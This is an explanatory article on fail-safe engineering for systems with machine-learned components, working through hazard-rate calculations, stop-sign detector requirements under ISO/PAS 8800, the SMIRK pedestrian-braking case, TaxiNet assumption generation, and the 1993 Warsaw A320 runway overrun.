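# Fail-safe design for systems with learned components: stating and testing assumptions about model performance

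## What does it mean for a system to fail safely, and what changes when a part of it is learned?

Fail-safe design, which is much older than software, means arranging a system so that when one part fails, the whole ends up in a state that harms no one. On a train with air brakes, compressed air holds the brakes off. If a brake line splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes go on, even if no one has noticed the leak. In a lift, tension in the cable keeps the brakes clear of the rails, so they clamp if the cable snaps.

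Engineers now build learned components into cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants. A learned component, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image, is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from rules written by people. Such a part will sometimes be wrong even though nothing in it is broken, which does not happen with the air brake.

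A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to slow for a stop sign. The car may still cross the junction without an accident. The textbook chapter *Safety* similarly defines a hazard as a condition that is necessary for an accident but does not make one certain. A safe state is one that the system can reach and hold with acceptably low risk, which for a train usually means standing still. A system is fail-safe if it is designed so that a failure leads to a safe state.

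An airliner at cruising altitude cannot safely stop, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced function. This is why it has several engines, each with its own controls and fuel feed. Cars are a harder case because whether it is safe to stop changes from minute to minute. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but one stopped in the fast lane just past a bend is not.

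### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often a part does what its specification requires, while safety depends on whether the whole system avoids harm in its actual surroundings. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues against the common practice of treating reliability as a stand-in for safety. She points out that a gun is just as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, though firing it in the mall is far more dangerous. Her software example is the inertial reference system of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

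Making a part more reliable can make its failures worse. *Safety* borrows an example from Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high improves safety more than thicker walls do, even though the tank keeps its thinner, less reliable walls.

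The valve also shows that a safe system can contain an unreliable part. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the same textbook, applies this to a driverless light railway. A vision model that helps control the train doors will sometimes fail to detect a passenger in the doorway. When it does, pressure sensors keep the doors from trapping the passenger. The sensors don't make the model more accurate, but they reduce the consequence of its mistake from an injury to a delay of a few seconds.

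### What is different about a learned component

In an air brake, a leak itself triggers the safe response, because it lowers the pressure and low pressure applies the brakes. A detector that misses a stop sign triggers no such response. It returns "no sign" in the same format and just as quickly as it would on a road without one. Some other part of the system has to find the error, and several properties of learned components make that hard.

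One change is that a learned component has no complete written specification. For ordinary software, an engineer can state what a function should return and check the code against that statement. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of why engineers use machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the specification and notes that it will always be incomplete, since no one can collect every possible image, let alone every image paired with every possible laser scan. Engineers therefore have to assume a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms make this smoothness difficult to ensure.

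This looks worse given another claim in Leveson's column, that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements and not from code that departs from its requirements. Reviewers can still examine the requirements for the whole car, but for the detector inside it they have only a set of labelled photographs.

A learned component also has an error rate above zero from its first day of service, even when all its hardware works. The National Academies describe a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, as excellent, and contrast it with critical subsystems whose failure rates must stay below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose because one figure counts wrong photographs and the other counts subsystem failures, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If ten images an hour matter to safety, a 5% error rate means one error every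 two hours on average. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close this gap, so designers have to plan for substantial uncertainty about what the sensors have picked up.

The errors also cluster. Training usually minimises the average error, which a model can keep low by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If one person in 10,000 in the test data uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them and makes no other mistake scores 99.99%. Trying again won't help, because most trained models give the same output for the same input.

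Most classifiers produce a confidence score with each answer, but these scores alone are not a reliable warning of errors. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 99% of answers scored 0.99 are correct. Training does not guarantee this, and Bondavalli (2024), in workshop slides, cautions that confidence scores do not necessarily indicate the probability of being correct. Even good calibration holds only on average. A detector whose 0.99 answers are right 99% of the time could still give a wrong answer, with a score of 0.99, for every wheelchair user on the platform, if there are few enough of them.

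### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a car drives past a stop sign. Perhaps the camera's connector shook loose. That is a hardware fault, because something that worked has stopped working. Or perhaps the detector found the sign, but the braking code used feet instead of metres. That is a programming fault, which was in the code from the start but had no effect until a particular input triggered it. Or perhaps snow covered half the sign, and the detector returned "no sign" even though the camera's picture was clear and all the code ran as written. That is a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance that causes unsafe behaviour although nothing is broken.

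The car industry has separate standards for faults and functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with functional insufficiencies. These include insufficiencies of specification as well as of performance, so a system whose designer never considered hand-held stop signs at roadworks has one too. The category isn't peculiar to machine learning, since a hand-written radar algorithm that cannot pick out a stationary lorry also has a functional insufficiency. But nobody can inspect a learned component for such limits by reading it.

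These kinds of failure need different remedies. A second camera is a good defence against a loose connector, because two connectors rarely shake loose at the same time. Duplication doesn't help with the other failures, because a second copy of the braking code has the same unit error and a second copy of the detector misses the same snowy sign. Even separately trained models tend to make similar mistakes if they learned from the same data. A programmer can fix the unit error once. Retraining on photographs of snowy signs should lower the detector's miss rate on them, but probably not to zero, and somebody has to measure the improvement.

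### From a model error to a hazard

If the model will sometimes be wrong, the system needs a way to contain the errors, usually a runtime monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the model's inputs, outputs or surroundings during operation and signals when the system should stop relying on the model. The fallback is the controller, procedure or person that then takes over. Traffic lights have long had both. A conflict monitor detects contradictory signals, such as green in every direction, and switches the junction to flashing lights.

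With this arrangement, a model error can turn into a hazard by two routes. Either the monitor misses the error, or the monitor catches it and the fallback fails. That gives the event chain:

Hazard rate = demand rate × model error probability × (probability the monitor misses + probability it catches × probability the fallback fails)

A demand is an occasion on which a wrong output could put the system into the hazardous state. The hazard rate is H = D × e × (m + (1 − m) × f), where D is the demand rate, e is the model's error probability, m is the probability that the monitor misses the error, and f is the probability that the fallback fails.

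If a car meets 10 stop signs an hour and its detector misses 1 in 1,000, the detector makes 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 errors an hour. If the monitor misses 10% of those errors and the fallback fails on 1% of the ones the monitor catches, the bracketed term in the formula is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The hazard rate is then 0.01 × 0.109 = 0.00109 an hour, which means the car fails to slow for one stop sign in about 917 hours of driving. The detector's miss rate is a performance assumption, a statement of how often, and under what conditions, the system relies on the model to be right. Engineers can derive the miss rate they need by starting from a hazard rate they are willing to accept and running the formula backwards.

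Here is what happens to that rate if the designers improve one thing and leave the rest alone:

| Change | Hazard rate per hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00109 | – |
| Fallback never fails | 0.00100 | 8% |
| Monitor misses 5% instead of 10% | 0.000595 | 45% |
| Model errs half as often | 0.000545 | 50% |
| Monitor never misses | 0.00010 | 91% |

Making the fallback perfect would hardly reduce the hazard rate, because 0.00100 of the 0.00109 hazards an hour come from errors that the monitor missed, which never trigger the fallback. Only the remaining 0.00009 come from fallback failures. Halving the monitor's misses would nearly halve the total. With other numbers, improving the fallback could help more, as it would if the monitor missed 1% of errors and the fallback failed 20% of the time. It is therefore worth calculating how much each part contributes before deciding which to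 improve.

Leveson objects to this style of calculation. She reports that she has examined hundreds of accident reports, and says that virtually every accident involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her sample excludes systems that had the same kind of assessment and no accident, so it can't show how often such assessments are wrong. Her specific objections are stronger. She argues that these calculations leave out accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. This is true of the event chain, which counts only hazards that begin with a model error. She also objects that assessors assume failures are independent of each other.

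The event chain needs no such assumption if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The error probability has to be the probability of an error on a demand, which often differs from the error rate over all driving. The miss probability has to be the monitor's miss rate on the errors this model makes on demands, and the fallback's failure probability has to apply to the situations in which those errors occur and the monitor catches them. Figures from separate tests generally don't meet these conditions. For example, fog might cause most of the detector's errors, blind a monitor that uses the same camera, and coincide with wet roads on which the fallback brakes badly. Multiplying figures from three separate dry-weather tests would then give a probability that is far too low.

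Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, measured an effect of this kind in simulation. A robot arm had to place a small cube in a tray, and a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) served as the monitor, judging from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, while the monitor stayed the same. Failures in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the monitor wrongly accepted 50.0% of these failures after training, up from 31.1% before. In a larger share of them, the cube was below the tray's rim, where a low camera cannot easily show the gap beneath it. In a separate check, the monitor accepted 148 of 160 such cases, and none of 160 in which the cube was above the rim.

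The system as a whole still improved, with undetected failures of this type falling from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But multiplying the new failure rate by the old miss rate would have given a prediction of about 0.5%. These results cover one judge, one task and one camera position, and only 175 failures of this type remained in 10,000 attempts after training, so the exact size of the shift is somewhat uncertain. Just over half of the shift also appeared when the researchers refitted the arm's controller to all of its attempts, not just the successful ones.

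The shift can be large enough to cancel the improvement. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor, and found that further training could make the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle less safe. In the stop-sign example, if the detector improves from 1 error in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the remaining errors are harder and the monitor misses 25% of them instead of 10%, the hazard rate rises from 0.00109 to 0.00129 an hour. Any miss rate above about 21% would cancel the gain.

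*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) scores a monitor only together with the model it monitors. "Safety gain" compares the pair with the model alone, and "residual hazard" compares the pair with an ideal model that always gives the true answer. Both scores apply only to that pair, so a team that retrains the model has to measure the monitor again.

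## How good does the learned component have to be?

A learned component is good enough if the whole system's hazard rate stays below a level that someone has agreed to accept. Converting that level into a number that a team can test the component against takes several steps, and it is easy to overlook something at each one.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the vehicle's hazards and judge how severe the harm from each would be and whether anyone could still prevent it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) does this for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians, and identifies two hazards. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for no reason, which the paper rates as somewhat less severe, but the driver cannot counteract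 it.

The next step is to set a tolerable rate for each hazard. This is a decision about acceptable risk, which analysis of the design cannot settle. The required performance of the learned component follows from that rate. Suppose a manufacturer will accept one failure to slow for a stop sign in 50,000 miles. Brake faults and wrong maps also cause such failures, so the manufacturer might allot half of that rate to detector errors, or one failure in 100,000 miles. If the car meets 250 stop signs per 1,000 miles (10 an hour at an average of 40 miles an hour), it meets 25,000 signs in that distance, and detector errors can be allowed to cause a failure at one of them. In the event chain of the previous section, 10.9% of detector errors got past the monitor and the fallback. The detector can therefore be allowed to miss 1 sign in 25,000 × 0.109, or about 1 in 2,700.

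Without a monitor and fallback, the learned component must miss no more than 1 in 25,000. The allowable miss rate is therefore specific to one system, and it changes if somebody replaces the monitor.

### The stop-sign requirements

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a similar path for a real standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the British Standards Institution published his worked example. It starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs the car expects to meet, this gives a permissible probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins then takes into account the camera's frame rate, the number of frames in which the car must see a sign before it acts, its top speed and its worst-case braking. He arrives at these requirements:

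- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins names the factors behind the 95%, but he gives no value for the tolerated misses and doesn't show how to derive 95% from them. It is worth checking whether 95% is high enough.

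### Frames and signs

A car travelling at 20 m/s covers the last 80 metres before the sign in 4 seconds. At 10 frames a second, its camera captures 40 frames of the sign. If the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the sign in all 40 is 0.05⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵², which is effectively zero.

Suppose another detector never detects 5 signs in every 100, perhaps because they are faded or behind branches, but detects the other 95 in every frame. It also detects signs in 95% of frames, so it meets the requirement. But it misses 1 sign in 20, more than 130 times the rate of 1 in 2,700 derived above.

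Real detectors fall between these extremes. Consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart and show the same sign behind the same branch, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. Suppose a detector never detects 1% of signs and randomly misses 4% of frames showing the others. It misses just under 5% of frames overall and 1% of signs, practically all of which are the ones it never detects.

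SMIRK's results give some idea of how strongly misses cluster. On the images that Borg and colleagues kept back for verification, the pedestrian detector missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres, or 0.14%. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of runs of five consecutive frames would contain two or more of them. The measured figure was 0.13%, about 70 times higher. The images came from a simulator with clear weather and at most one pedestrian in view, which has fewer potential causes of a run of misses than a real road.

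The car also cannot use all 40 frames. To stop from speed v in distance d, it needs a constant deceleration of v²/2d. From 20 m/s, ignoring the time needed to process the image and apply the brakes, that gives:

| Distance at which the car first reliably sees the sign | Deceleration needed | Roughly what that means |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 2.5 m/s² | Comfortable |
| 67 m | 3.0 m/s² | Firm |
| 40 m | 5.0 m/s² | Hard, and perhaps too much for a wet road |
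| 25 m | 8.0 m/s² | An emergency stop on a dry road |

To stop without braking harder than 3 m/s², the car can use only the first six or seven frames. Hawkins leaves the system architect to decide in how many frames the car must detect a sign before it acts. Suppose it needs 4 of the first 6. A detector that misses 5% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, then fails at about 1 sign in 450, six times too often. So detecting the sign in 95% of frames may not be enough, even on the favourable assumption that misses are independent.

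A requirement stated per sign rather than per frame would avoid most of this. It could require the detector to report a sign in at least 4 of the first 6 frames within 80 metres, on all but 1 in 2,700 approaches. But thousands of frames of one sign would then count as very few tests, so the team would have to find many more signs.

### False detections

The clause on false detections has two readings. It could require the detector to report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. Or it could require the detector never to give a confidence score above 99% to a sign that isn't there, which would allow any number of false detections with a score of 98%. Hawkins probably means the first, since his other requirements also concern how often the detector is right. But a supplier could build to either reading and claim to have met the requirement.

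If the 1% limit on false detections applies to the share of frames, it is loose. A camera running at 10 frames a second takes 36,000 pictures an hour, so the limit allows about 360 false detections an hour. If the camera passes 10 stop signs in that hour and each appears in 40 frames, a detector that finds the sign in 95% of those frames makes 380 correct detections. Nearly half of the detector's detections could therefore be false while it still meets the limit.

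These are unfiltered detections, and the car doesn't have to brake for each one. If it acts only on three detections in a row, and false detections are independent, a false alarm gets through about once in 28 hours. But false detections probably cluster. Hawkins gives trees and advertising boards as examples of things a detector might mistake for a stop sign, and a board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If the 360 false detections come in runs of 40, the car detects nine phantom signs an hour and the filter removes none of them. Hawkins also mentions a check against the car's GPS position, which could help more because the map's errors have little to do with what an advertising board looks like.

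### What a single score conceals

Hawkins next turns the three requirements into one that a machine-learning team can use directly: the detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. Under a further requirement, the detector must achieve the same score across listed ranges of weather, lighting and sign damage.

Mean average precision measures the performance of a detector that draws boxes on each image and gives each box a confidence score. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a set threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together (intersection over union). Precision is the fraction of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real signs that it finds. If the team lowers the confidence score at which it accepts a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision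 is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of this area over several object classes, or sometimes over several overlap thresholds.

An average precision score alone can't show that a detector meets all three original requirements. For example, one detector might find 90% of signs with no false detections but never find the remaining 10% at any threshold, while another finds every sign but has one false box in ten at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 0.90 and pass, but the first misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows, while the second misses none. Hawkins does require the team to justify that its threshold satisfies all three requirements, and he warns that this takes an understanding of how the measures combine.

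Precision also depends on how many test images contain a sign. In a set where every image has one, the detector has few chances to report a sign that isn't there. On the road in the example above, almost 99% of frames have no stop sign.

The 1.2-metre limit loses the most in the conversion. Hawkins asks the team to show that an overlap poor enough to violate the score would also violate the distance limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres produces a poor overlap. This holds for sideways errors. If a sign is 75 cm wide, shifting the box by the equivalent of 25 cm already reduces the overlap to 0.5, a common threshold for a correct box. It doesn't hold for errors in distance. A box in the right place but with half the right area also has an overlap of 0.5, and a car that judged distance from the sign's apparent size would put a sign 80 metres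 away at 113 metres.

### SMIRK's requirements and results

SMIRK is a useful comparison because Borg and colleagues published both the requirements and the measurements. Its radar detects an object ahead, and if a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a learned detector judges from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the out-of-distribution detector, then rejects images that look too unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. These are the main results on the verification images:

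| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of 5 frames with 2 or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

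(The top row divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, which is why 96.1% found and 0.14% missed can both be true.)

The bottom row sets a requirement for consecutive frames, which the stop-sign example lacks. As written, it requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one frame. The results allow 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%, and Borg and colleagues conclude on that basis that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Neither version of the system meets them all under the written limit. The detector alone has too many false positives, and adding the second network reduces those but produces too many runs of misses.

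The second network cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The verification images show three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Over all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the construction worker. He is not in the training data, but neither are the other two. In operation the consequences could be worse than the frame counts suggest, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly. One wrong rejection can therefore make it ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

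False positives also need careful interpretation, because a box that covers too little of a pedestrian counts as one even though braking for it would be right. The second network rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification images, which the car should ignore, so the 23 remaining false positives were badly fitting boxes on pedestrians.

The team adapted its performance requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection and took the 93% from an example in a guidance document, then checked that it seemed to work for SMIRK. That is understandable for a demonstrator that will only ever run in a simulator. But because none of the limits comes from a tolerable hazard rate, meeting them does not show how many pedestrians the car would hit.

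The team also ran the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK began to brake at the earliest possible frame in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had hardly slowed by the time it hit them. No improvement to the detector would have prevented that collision, so the designers would have to lower the car's speed or trigger the braking earlier.

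### Weighting errors by their consequences

All the measures so far count errors, but some errors have much worse consequences than others. A car that misses a stop sign at 78 metres but detects it at 76 can still brake normally, while one that doesn't detect it until 25 metres has to make an emergency stop. An obvious remedy is to weight each type of error, for example by the probability that it leads to harm multiplied by the severity of the harm, and add up the weighted errors. For the stop sign, the weight could depend on the deceleration the car needs once it detects the sign.

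Default measures are often very different from this. The default formula for choosing the best version of SMIRK's detector during training gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This mainly rewards tightly fitting boxes, which make little difference to whether the car should brake. Borg and colleagues replaced the formula with average precision at an overlap of 0.5, because a simpler measure is easier to explain to an assessor, but the new measure still gives every missed pedestrian the same weight.

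The right weights depend on the system around the model. In SMIRK, the driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for needless braking. If nobody is in the driver's seat, a missed pedestrian should count for much more, even with the same detector. In a weighted total, enough avoided false stops can also offset an additional missed pedestrian, so it is safer to set a separate limit for each hazard and use the weights within those limits.

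### Contracts and the weakest assumption

The stop-sign figures all describe what one part of the system can rely on from another, and engineers usually write such guarantees as contracts. Under a contract, a component guarantees G if its environment satisfies an assumption A, and guarantees nothing otherwise. The detector's contract might be that if the sign is unobstructed and visibility exceeds 100 metres, it reports the sign before the car is within 67 metres. The braking controller's contract takes the detector's guarantee as its assumption. If the controller receives the report by 67 metres, it stops the car in time. If both components meet their contracts and the detector's assumption holds, the car stops in time.

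People normally have to guess what the controller needs from the detector, but these requirements can also be computed. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes them for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is heading. A controller then turns the aircraft left or right, or keeps it straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35° of the centreline's direction.

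The method analyzes the system without the network. In the simplest version, the researchers divide position into three bands and heading into another three, giving nine possible states and nine possible estimates. They first check that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct, which exposes any mistakes in the controller. Then they allow the estimates to take any value. A program works backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, and rules out every estimate that would lead to them. The remaining estimates define the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on perception that still keeps the system safe. In this model, the system is guaranteed to be safe if and only if the network satisfies that assumption.

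The result allows much more error in some states than in others. If the aircraft is in the middle band and pointing straight ahead, no single estimate can cause a violation, however wrong it is. If the aircraft is right of centre and heading further right, the controller must turn left, and three of the nine estimates make it do so. One of these is correct, and the other two are acceptable even though they get either the position or the heading wrong.

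The researchers also measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images. Multiplying those rates, and treating errors of position and heading as independent (as the researchers do in their own model), gives the following:

| True state | Estimates that are safe | Chance that the estimate is exactly right | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, heading straight | 9 of 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Right of centre, heading straight | 6 of 9 | 41% | 88% |
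| Right of centre, heading right | 3 of 9 | 31% | 74% |

Counting only exact answers understates how well the network performs, since more than half of its wrong answers are harmless even in the bottom row. But the network is least accurate where the aircraft has the least room for error, and about one estimate in four there is unsafe. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared a vision-controlled aircraft with an ideal one by computing the starting positions from which each would end in a violation. It found a similar pattern, with vision errors causing the most trouble near the edges of the runway. An average over all test images would not reveal this if most of them showed an aircraft near the centreline.

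A requirement such as "in this state, the estimate must be one of these three" is easy to test on labelled images, and the project's industrial partner uses requirements like this to help specify the network. The computation was fast even with position divided more finely, into 101 bands. The model of the aircraft and controller then had 92,709 states, and a laptop produced an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds. However, the guarantee covers only the model, in which the aircraft moves in whole bands and turns by fixed amounts.

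A bigger limitation is that the assumption forbids all unsafe estimates, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a network never makes one. If a system will sometimes be wrong, engineers need to know the probability of a hazard. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates one such probability for the same aircraft. It replaces the camera and network with a table of how often the network mistakes each state for each other state, and a program then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This calculation goes from measured errors to a hazard probability, the opposite direction from deriving a requirement, but a team could repeat it with better error rates until the hazard probability is low enough.

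Their calculation assumes that the test images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Because the error rates are estimates, the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the result, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The model also draws a new error from the table at each step, regardless of the error at the previous step. The same assumption gave 10⁻⁵² for the stop sign. But a shadow on the taxiway that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next, and the aircraft will keep turning the wrong way.

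Later work relaxes this in part. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table of errors for each environmental condition, so errors that share a cause such as poor light can occur together. Within one condition, the error at each step is still drawn separately. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) replaces the table with a limit on error size that is higher in states where the network performs badly. It sets the limit by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past errors to find a bound that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability, provided the new case resembles the old ones. *Refining Perception Contracts*, a 2023 study of vision-based landing, likens its contracts to the weakest assumptions described here.

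*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises much of the work on generating assumptions for offering no guarantee that accounts for the limited number of test images. Conformal bounds do offer such a guarantee, but if a bound holds for 95% of single estimates, the other 5% could still come one after another, as with the stop signs that the detector always misses.

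## What does a performance figure assume about the operating environment?

Suppose a detector misses 1 stop sign in 5,000 in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog. If 1% of the signs a car passes are in fog, the detector misses about 1 in 3,400 overall, which is within the limit of 1 in 2,700 derived in the previous section. If 5% are in fog, it misses about 1 in 1,450, nearly twice the limit. The detector is the same in both cases, so a team that reports a single miss rate has made an assumption about the weather, even if the team didn't state it.

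If p is the share of signs in fog, the overall miss rate in this example is 0.0002 × (1 − p) + 0.01 × p, which stays below 1 in 2,700 as long as p is below about 1.7%. Somebody can compare that limit with weather records. The assumption about fog is easy to find, but most of the assumptions behind a performance figure are harder to find.

### Requirements, specifications and the world

Software engineers had a way of writing down such assumptions long before they put neural networks in cars. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes a requirement R, a specification S and an environment assertion E. The requirement is something the customer wants to be true in the world, such as the car stopping at the line. The specification describes only what the machine does at its boundary with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and sends. The environment assertion, also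 called a domain assumption, describes how the world behaves regardless of the machine. The three should satisfy:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts E and S must be able to deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. Jackson developed the framework with the computer scientist Pamela Zave. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), calls it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

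If E is false, software can meet its specification perfectly and the requirement can still fail. This happened to an airliner in 1993.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Airliners use ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), reverse thrust and wheel brakes to slow down after landing. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in the air could cause a crash, so the A320's software unlocked them only when its sensors indicated a landing. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the reversers unlocked only when both main landing-gear legs were compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg. The spoilers unlocked either under that same condition or when wheel speed exceeded 72 knots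 on both sides.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. The pilot also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more, and the runway was covered in water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end, and one of the pilots and a passenger died.

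The aircraft was in working order, and its software did what the designers intended. R was that the spoilers and reversers should be available whenever the aircraft was on the runway. S was that the software would unlock them when the legs or wheels met the conditions above. E was that an aircraft on the runway would soon meet those conditions. E is true of an ordinary landing, but it was false for nine seconds of this fast, banked landing on a wet runway. The extra speed, a precaution the airline's manual allowed in windshear, made E less likely to hold.

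The commission blamed the crew's decisions more than the software, because the tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the braking logic had limited what they could do. The aircraft covered 755 metres of runway in the nine seconds, and the commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more than it had, so earlier braking might have stopped it in time. The crew could not override the logic, and the commission recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override.

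The A320's software used compressed landing gear legs and spinning wheels as signs of a landing. Jackson describes a similar substitution in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve.

A learned component needs a much bigger assumption about its environment. A team can usually specify only statistical performance, for example that the detector misses no more than 1 in 2,700 signs like those in the test set. To conclude from this that the car is safe, the team has to include in E, the environment assumptions, the claim that signs on the road resemble the test signs in every respect that affects the detector, and nobody has a complete list of those respects.

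### Writing down the operating conditions

The ODD states the conditions that engineers are prepared to make claims about. ISO 34503, the road-vehicle standard for specifying an ODD, groups these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). An ODD for the stop-sign car might include British town streets and rural roads at up to 45 mph, and exclude snow and visibility below 100 metres.

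Hawkins uses this structure for the car's surroundings and separately defines the form of the input, such as image size and resolution. The team adds detail to the ODD as it learns what affects the detector. He then lists six features, across which the detector must keep its required average precision:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
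| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on each "viable" combination, which presumably excludes cases such as a low sun in the dark, but he doesn't say how many remain. His dataset has about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of traffic sign, and he wants the same number of images for each class. That gives about 1,200 images of stop signs, or fewer than one per combination. Even if half the combinations never occur, each of the others has only about 1.4 images, before the team sets any aside for testing.

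A team could aim only to cover every pair of levels, such as high rain with a severely damaged sign. There are only 183 pairs, and one image covers 15 of them. But this would not guarantee any images that combine three difficult conditions, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, which Hawkins gives as an example of a particularly hard case. He has the team add such cases deliberately, on the advice of people who know what has troubled human drivers and earlier automated systems.

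The levels also need definitions. Jackson recommends giving every basic term a rule for recognising what it refers to, and "medium rain" has no such rule until someone defines it in millimetres per hour. Hawkins calls his list simplified, so he may have left the definitions out deliberately, but without them two teams could make the same entries in the table and mean quite different weather.

The National Academies caution that simple changes to an image often cannot represent real changes in conditions such as weather. Fog is an example. Hawkins's team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to test images and finds that the chosen model keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that such a result might lead to a limit on the fog in which the car may operate. Setting that limit requires knowing what visibility in metres corresponds to a haze level of 0.5. There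 may be no single answer, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while evenly spread haze fades them all alike.

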